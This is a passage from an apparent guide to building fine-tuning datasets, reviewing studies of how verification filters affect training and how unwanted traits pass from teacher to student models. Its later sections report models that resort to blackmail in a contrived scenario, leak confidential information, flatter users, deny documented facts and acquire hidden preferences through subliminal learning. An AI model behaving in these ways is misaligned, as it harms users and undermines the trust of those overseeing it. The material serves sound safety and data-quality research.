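Losing hard problems could matter a great deal. Gureja and colleagues compared a training set of 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems with one of 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy problems. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, even though the solutions in that set had to pass only 60% of their tests. No change to the tests themselves made as large a difference.

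They then varied the share of tests that a solution had to pass, from 10% to 100%. Thresholds of 60–80% gave the best results in most programming languages. The benefit depended on the tests, as the invented figures above would suggest. On LBPP, a benchmark of harder problems, reducing the threshold to 70% lowered the score by half a point with minimal tests and raised it by about one point with structured tests.

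GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also replaced the tests as filters, each choosing one solution per problem that it considered correct. Training on their choices worked about as well as training on solutions that passed all the structured tests, and better than training on solutions filtered with minimal tests. Only about a third of the examples overlapped between either judge's selection and the structured tests' selection, and about half overlapped between the two judges' selections.

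The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2 to 4 points from relaxed thresholds or judges. For the judges, much of this gain probably comes from replacing weak tests, since strict structured tests gained about as much over the minimal ones. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the gain from keeping examples that fail tests.

Every run in the main experiments used some verification. The closest thing to an unverified run is a comparison on 41,000 problems, each with one solution labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. The solutions labelled correct passed 85% of their tests on average, and those labelled incorrect passed 5%. Training on the solutions labelled correct produced a model that scored 3 points higher. Both sets covered the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the gap, and correctness does matter.

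The generated tests deserved limited trust. Programmers reviewed 300 Python examples, 200 that had passed the minimal tests and 100 that had failed. Only 21% of the test sets were both correct and complete, and another 54% were correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. The generated tests agreed with the experts' tests barely more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.07).

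### Failed attempts by terminal agents

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) report even greater apparent harm from filtering. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt synthetic tasks in a command-line terminal and recorded each attempt as a trajectory, the full sequence of commands, outputs and reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the trajectories and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

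| Trajectories kept | Number | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Only complete ones | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

The model trained on everything solved about eleven tasks, while the two trained on filtered sets solved six and four or five. If the ± figures are standard errors, the gap between the first and last rows is about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gap between the two filtered sets could easily be due to chance.

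Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts show the model realistic errors and how to recover from them. They also point out that filtering discarded more than half of the data. The filtered and unfiltered sets were never equal in size, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Another of their results makes lost volume a less convincing explanation. The full set combines 139,841 trajectories on tasks built from a list of terminal skills and 124,366 on tasks adapted from existing problems. The skill-based part alone scored 12.4%, the same as the full set, while the adapted part alone scored 6.2%. Removing the adapted trajectories, nearly half of the data, therefore did not lower the score. If the filters removed more of the skill-based trajectories than of the adapted ones, that could account for much of the drop in score after filtering. A breakdown of the filtered sets by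 source would show whether they did.

The team also compared training on all trajectories with training on only the complete ones, using a separate collection of mathematics, coding and software-repair prompts that had no tests. Training on the full set gave a score of 9.7% and training on the filtered set gave 8.1%, a difference well within the uncertainty. For mathematics alone, the filtered set gave slightly better results.

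### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

Two other studies did control for size. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what was left. They also drew 31,600 at random as a baseline. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the model they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For mathematics data, the results were:

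| Answers kept | Examples | Mathematics score | Average of all benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Approved by a GPT judge | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |

The model trained on the judge's selection scored 3.4 points lower in mathematics than the one trained on the random half, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. The two sets were the same size, so the judge must have chosen worse training examples, whether or not their answers were more often correct. No method of filtering answers clearly beat keeping all of them in mathematics, code or science. But keeping only the questions that a model rated hardest, or that produced the longest responses, raised scores over random choice by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code.

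In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) worked on agents that repair software. A teacher model changed some code, and a description of that change became the task for a second attempt. The check scored the second attempt by the share of the first attempt's changed lines that it reproduced. Training sets selected at different score thresholds, including zero, gave similar results when they were the same size, up to 7,400 trajectories.

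Shen and colleagues conclude that verification made no significant difference, but this is limited evidence that the results were equal. The p-value was 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and the scores differed by up to 2.9 points. Scores typically varied by 1.2 points between runs, so three runs per condition could miss a difference of one or two points. A low score also doesn't prove that an attempt was wrong, since the same problem often has several good fixes.

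### Reasoning that ends in the wrong answer

The strongest challenge to strict filtering comes from worked solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes backtracks. One training set had 4,618 traces with correct final answers, another had about as many with wrong answers, and others had corrupted versions of the correct traces.

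| Training data | Average of four mathematics tests |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Correct answers, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct answers, every digit randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct answers, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Traces with wrong answers produced two thirds of the improvement. Shuffling the steps removed all of it, even though the final written solution stayed intact. The model seems to have learned mainly how to organise a long solution, using mathematical knowledge it already had. (On AIME 2024, the hardest test, correct traces led by 40% to 30%, but that is only three problems.)

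*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits in smaller models, but the advantage of correct answers was often larger. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Task | Human-written solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
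| Python problems (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | – | 16% | 36% |

Wrong-answer traces beat human-written solutions, probably because a model's wording is closer to what the trained model would produce itself. The human solutions also became more useful when a larger model paraphrased them. These results are a reason to choose the source of the traces carefully, but they are little help in deciding whether to filter them. For a builder who already has model-written traces, the last two columns matter more. There, traces with correct answers did better in three of the four comparisons and more than doubled the score on Countdown.

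Traces with wrong answers also vary widely in how flawed they are. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten wrong-answer traces from the larger Gemma model and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. They then asked the generator for completely flawed reasoning, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma's score on MATH fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the traces were flawed in this way, and to 8% when all of them were. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 12% without worked examples in the prompt.

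In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter solutions, using either 1,000 of its own traces or only the 421 with correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on one competition and 53.3% on another, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for the model trained on the filtered set. Filtering had removed mostly long attempts at difficult problems.

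These results are too unstable to justify including wrong answers in a small training set. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per problem, the full method scores only 32.7% on the second competition, about the same as the filtered set in the ablation. The sets also differed in size, and training on either one lowered the model's score on the first competition from its original 73.3%.

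### Why wrong examples help in one study and harm in another

Traces with wrong answers help when the model has a lot to learn from their form. In the experiment of Li and colleagues, Qwen did not yet write long, self-correcting solutions, and learning to do so added almost ten points. A few wrong numbers in the traces reduced that gain but did not eliminate it.

When there is less to gain from fine-tuning, wrong examples can leave a model worse than it was before. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained models on their own answers and deliberately replaced 75% of these with wrong ones. The replacement lowered the score of ordinary fine-tuning by 5.7 points, to 4.4 below the original model, which implies that fine-tuning had previously gained only 1.3 points. The paper's own method, which shows the generated answer to a teacher copy of the model instead of having the model imitate it, lost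 only 1.9 points. Even so, two quality filters together improved that method by 5 points.

The controlled-noise experiments in the previous section mostly corrupted short answers, such as a sentiment label or the day in a function call. These examples contain little to learn besides the answer, but a long failed attempt at a proof may contain twenty sound steps and one mistake.

The choice of test matters too. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on wrong reasoning with correct answers matched or beat other models on the final answer, but their intermediate steps were less accurate. Those errors are a serious fault if users will rely on the reasoning.

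### When to be strict and when to be lenient

A simple rule helps to weigh these results. Let p be the share of sound examples in a group that a check rejects, b the benefit of adding a sound one, and h the harm from adding a faulty one. The group is worth keeping if

p·b > (1 − p)·h, or equivalently p > h / (b + h)

If a faulty example does as much harm as a sound one does good, the builder should keep the group when more than half of it is sound. If a faulty example does three times as much harm, at least three quarters must be sound. Nobody can measure the harm and benefit exactly, but the rule shows whether each feature of a project favors keeping or removing the group.

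Strict filtering makes the most sense when the dataset is small, the task is factual or bound to a schema, or the same errors recur. In a small dataset, a few repeated errors can outnumber the correct examples of a skill. In factual tasks, the answer is most of what the model has to learn. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it for social bias. Traces with correct answers gave the best results, a mix of correct and incorrect came next, and traces with incorrect answers did clearly worse. In *SAFE* (2026), which trains a model to verify reasoning against evidence, adding 5,300 examples its pipeline had flagged as unverifiable consistently lowered accuracy.

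Lenient filtering makes more sense for a large set of hard tasks with unreliable tests, especially if most of each example is useful even when the ending is wrong. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) kept all 583,000 of its general reasoning examples because filtering by length or difficulty lowered performance, a drop it attributes to less varied answers. This result supports keeping varied answers, but those filters didn't test correctness.

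The builder can be strict with one check and lenient with another. A call without a required parameter is invalid however hard the question was, so there is no reason to relax the schema validator. It makes more sense to relax a generated test that rejects half of the correct solutions. Repairing a rejected example, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, can also save a hard question without keeping its faulty answer. In their fine-tuning experiments, however, the size of the generator mattered more than either filtering or repair.

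### A test for a particular project

The easiest first step is to copy the FLAMES experiment. The builder runs the filter on a few hundred examples known to be sound, grouped by difficulty, and compares the groups' rejection rates. If the rates are low and similar, a difficulty bias is unlikely to be a problem. If the filter rejects far more of the hard examples, a training comparison is worthwhile.

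Suppose the builder of a function-calling set generates 10,000 candidates that pass the schema checks, 40% of them hard. The strict semantic filter accepts 20% of the hard candidates and 60% of the others, which leaves 800 hard examples and 3,600 others. The hard share has fallen from 40% to 18%. The builder can now make four training sets of 2,000 examples each:

| Training set | How the builder draws it |
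| --- | --- |
| Random | From all 10,000 candidates |
| Strict | At random from the 4,400 accepted examples |
| Relaxed | At random from those that pass a lower threshold |
| Strict, original mix | All 800 accepted hard examples and 1,200 of the others |

Comparing the two strict sets shows how much losing hard examples hurts the model. Comparing the random set with the strict set in its original mix comes closer to showing how much removing faults helps. The sets should also have the same mix of tools and, if the examples vary greatly in length, the same total number of tokens. Training a fifth model on all 4,400 accepted examples would show whether the extra volume matters.

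The test questions need answers that people have checked, and the filter's own judge shouldn't grade the models. The builder should report scores for easy and hard questions separately.

Each training set also needs several runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the number of runs per set needed to make a difference of d equal to two standard errors is

n = 8s² / d²

With the 1.2 points that Shen and colleagues measured, this gives about 12 runs per set for a one-point difference, 3 for two points and 2 for three points. Even with that many runs, a true difference of that size would reach two standard errors only about half the time. With only three runs per set, a project can detect a large mistake in its filter, but it can't distinguish thresholds whose scores differ by one point.

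## Traits that pass through both kinds of check

The last of the six faults in the weather example was a correct call followed by an answer that flatters the user. This passes every rule, as well as a judge that only checks whether the call fits the question. A builder who expects flattery can add a question about it to the judge's prompt, but that doesn't help with traits that nobody thought of or that no single example shows clearly.

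Suppose people would open 5% of answers with a compliment and the generator opens 30% of them that way. A judge that reads one example at a time has no good reason to reject any of these answers, because each compliment is harmless and the fault is only in how often they appear. But a model trained on this data minimizes its loss by opening 30% of its answers with a compliment, just as it would by repeating a common mistake at the rate in its data.

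### A case where filtering works

Filters can remove an unwanted trait when a distinct group of examples causes it. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on data with a known fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Four methods scored every example for how much it seemed to contribute to the misalignment:

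- **LLM judge.** Gemini 3 Flash read the example and gave it a score from −5 to 5. The prompt told it to look for indirect influence and ignore the topic.
- **Probe.** A model wrote some responses that showed the behaviour strongly and others that showed the opposite. A simple classifier learned to tell them apart from a model's internal activations, and then scored the training examples. The score is w · (h − μ), where h is the example's average activation, μ is the average over the whole training set and w is the direction the classifier learned.
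- **Activations.** This method measures how fine-tuning changed the activations on questions that bring out the behaviour. An example scores highly if its own activations changed in a similar direction.
- **EK-FAC.** This method uses gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced the model's answers to such questions.

Each filter removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores. Rosser and Lee then trained a model on the other 6,000 and asked it eight questions 100 times each.

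| Filter | Risky examples removed | Risky share of the remaining data | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed only 163 risky examples, and the model trained on its selection gave no misaligned answers out of 800, though the true rate could be up to about 0.4%. The activation method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. The activation method may have found the more influential examples, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

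This test was easy in some ways. All the bad examples came from one source and covered one subject, and each filter removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones, a number that someone building a dataset rarely knows.

### Broad behaviours in OLMo 3

The same methods did much worse on ordinary data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an intermediate version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples from its published fine-tuning set. They picked seven behaviours that seemed to increase with fine-tuning: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

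For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and retrained the model. They compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Only refusal clearly fell further with targeted removal. For the other six behaviours, the scoring methods did little or no better than chance. (The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant.)

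Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. A keyword search for those 50 would have been a more direct test, because the judge's prompt for this behaviour listed compliance, deference and hedging as the signs to look for, not the phrase itself.

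Rosser and Lee also trained models on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. The increase in refusal disappeared, but returned when they added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding set. Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples, while almost any of the data produces the more general behaviours.

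Bold text should be the easiest of the seven traits to remove, since a program can find the asterisks that mark it. Rosser and Lee stripped the asterisks from the training data and found that the model used bold text as often as before. A reader who attempted a quick replication disagreed in the comments on the post. The reader found that removing the asterisks from the right part of the data did reduce bold text, and understood the original test to have changed only the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the model's answers to chat-format questions before this fine-tuning, whereas Rosser and Lee reported 29% before and 96% after. The replication used different questions and may have errors of its own, but it makes the bold-text result too uncertain to rely on.

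Another problem is that some of the measured increase in each of the seven behaviours may simply come from the model learning to answer questions at all. It gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. When Rosser and Lee started the replies of the model from before fine-tuning with "Okay", it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most of the behaviours and matched it on some. Filtering the fine-tuning data can't be expected to remove a habit that the model already had.

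### Replacing the teacher's responses

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups scored about the same on a range of safety tests, so later training seems to have changed the behaviours tested very little. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families.

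The second post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traces three unwanted traits of Gemini. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying only the model that wrote the responses.

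The student (the model that learns from the teacher's responses) showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely went away with OLMo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the result was similar with responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the responses.

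The team then looked for the prompts that produced each trait. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts, and OLMo's for the rest, was enough to cause date confusion. Using OLMo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Swapping responses on the 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effects on blackmail. But dropping these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on either trait.

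One reason may be that a model with no examples of role-play has to generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses, which seem to lead to the same behaviour. Replacing the deleted examples gives the model a different behaviour to learn.

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with open models from different companies. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which used blackmail in nearly every run of the scenario, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Of the 20,000 training prompts, 844 involved role-play.

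| Training data for the student | Runs with blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play responses rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The transfer depended on the student model. Two smaller models trained on Gemma's responses showed blackmail in at most about 3% of runs, though one of them was probably too weak to follow the scenario.

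Conmy's test of political censorship shows that a trait can leave little visible evidence in the data. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Conmy trained the student, Llama 3.2 3B, on Qwen's responses to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four that a classifier had flagged as sensitive. The student denied about 1% of the facts before training and about 35% afterward. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced this to around 5%.

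### Tool calls with the harmful steps removed

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) found a similar effect in data much closer to the weather example. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, some with harmful steps such as lowering the priority of another program's process. Dixit used the same model to remove every harmful step from a copy of the data. Other sets contained only harmless records from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often it leaked confidential information in an unrelated test scenario.

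| Training data | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. The instruction to include them had presumably also affected the other steps, perhaps through the choice or order of tools, but the experiment can't show how. The tool names looked ordinary.

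Gemini's records led to somewhat more leaks than Claude's, although both generators had the same tasks and the same harmless instructions. This difference is less certain than the others, because the confidence intervals barely separate and the leak test used only one scenario. General safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they would not have shown which dataset was worse.

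### Subliminal learning

The most extreme case uses data with no apparent meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
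4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

The format filter in the original experiments was fairly strict. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that it removed 23–38% of the number data and that the preference for cats still got through. A judge would have no reason to reject the remaining data, since lists of numbers don't mention cats.

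Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share an initialisation, meaning that both started from the same weights. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let δ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ, and

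δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the two models started from different weights, δ is large and the approximation no longer holds.

The calculation doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Training the student on numbers the teacher generated gives it a similar vector. Different models represent the same preference with different vectors, which would explain why the effect depends on the model.

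Newer experiments show that a shared initialisation makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control model did, and among these the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and pretraining data order, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen and a Llama student trained on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent.

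Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, so much of the preference came from how often each number appeared, as with the compliments in the weather answers. In the OLMo models, only 5–36% remained, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in those models.

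Subliminal learning can also pass on a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model did not, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the effect weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. It also depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later work that found the effect at every rank when the learning rate and amount of data suited that rank, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model without LoRA. The effect seems less specific to LoRA than Nief and colleagues argue, though it is still sensitive to the settings.

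### Rival explanations

Google DeepMind's second post lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Four of them, somewhat simplified, cover most of the evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Some flagged examples are borderline | Much stricter filtering of distress barely helped |
| Subliminal learning | Meaningless data can carry a trait | Blackmail and censorship passed between model families |
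| The model already had the behaviour | Coding data alone brings out most of the OLMo habits | A new teacher removed two of Gemini's traits |
| The responses imply a type of assistant, and the student adopts its other traits too | Deleting the relevant prompts changes little | Gemini's three traits did not rise and fall together |

The evidence on mild examples comes from Conmy's test of distress. One pass of a judge removed 1,011 of 20,000 responses, and combining several passes removed 1,988. The student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10 after one pass and 0.63 after several, a difference well within the variation between runs. This counts against the idea that a few missed examples are responsible, but all the passes used the same kind of judge, so they could all miss a subtler association. Conmy notes, for instance, that later work suggests general political content may explain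 some of the censorship result.

DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning is that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initialisations. Tang and colleagues' results weaken this argument because they show that some transfer is possible without a shared initialisation. The size of the effect is a better argument. Number lists have only a small effect across model families, but the blackmail rate of Conmy's student rose from 4.7% to 25.8% with a teacher from another company. Ordinary text seems to transfer more between different models than numbers do, probably because some of what it transfers is meaning.

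The third explanation fits the OLMo 3 result well but can't fully explain the Gemini one, because there the pretrained model stayed the same while the teacher changed. The fourth allows for both results but is the hardest to test, since almost any pattern of transfer is consistent with some type of assistant. Conmy ruled out one simple version of it. After every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names was removed, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

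A more decisive experiment would have a third model, without the trait, paraphrase all the teacher's responses. The wording probably carried the trait if it disappeared, and the content probably did if it survived. Dixit cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits passed between model families and survived such a paraphrase of the whole dataset. This suggests that the content carried them, although Conmy questions whether the filters in that work had caught indirect hints, such as an association between London and rain.

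### Choosing the generator and testing the result

The builder can test candidate generators for unwanted behaviour before generating any data. In DeepMind's experiments, teachers with more of a trait generally produced students with more of it, but the students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. A better test is a small pilot in which two generators answer the same prompts and the builder fine-tunes a copy of the same model on each set of responses. Any difference in behaviour between the two copies then comes from the generator, apart from random variation between runs.

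Using a generator with a different base model from the student makes subliminal learning much weaker, but Conmy's results show that it doesn't prevent other kinds of transfer. The judge also needs care, because a model can pass on a trait by choosing examples as well as by writing them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a teacher that has been given a trait.

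If the builder knows which prompts are sensitive, replacing the responses works better than deleting them. In Conmy's experiment, rewriting 844 responses cut blackmail by two thirds, while deleting them had no effect. Dixit's results suggest that it is better to ask for harmless records from the start than to ask for mixed ones and cut out the harmful steps. Filtering is still worthwhile when a trait appears in a few recognisable places. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that removing individual tokens worked well for behaviours confined to short passages and less reliably for diffuse ones.

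Traits that nobody has thought of are harder. For a student that shares the teacher's base model, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose fine-tuning it separately on several different tasks from the same teacher and comparing the changes in its weights. The skills vary from task to task, but an inherited trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

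S⁻¹ · D

where D is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Strengthening the model along this direction makes the trait obvious, and removing the direction suppresses it. The method worked for animal preferences in one Qwen model. It always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to look at what the strengthened model does.

Whatever the data looked like, the builder should test the trained model on subjects unrelated to the task and compare its answers with those the model gave before fine-tuning. For a function-calling model, these subjects could include personal advice, political questions and situations where it has access to confidential information. The test should use the system prompt that users will have, since some traits appear only with a particular prompt. A small test, like a small audit of the data, can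 easily miss rare behaviour, so the builder needs several hundred answers.
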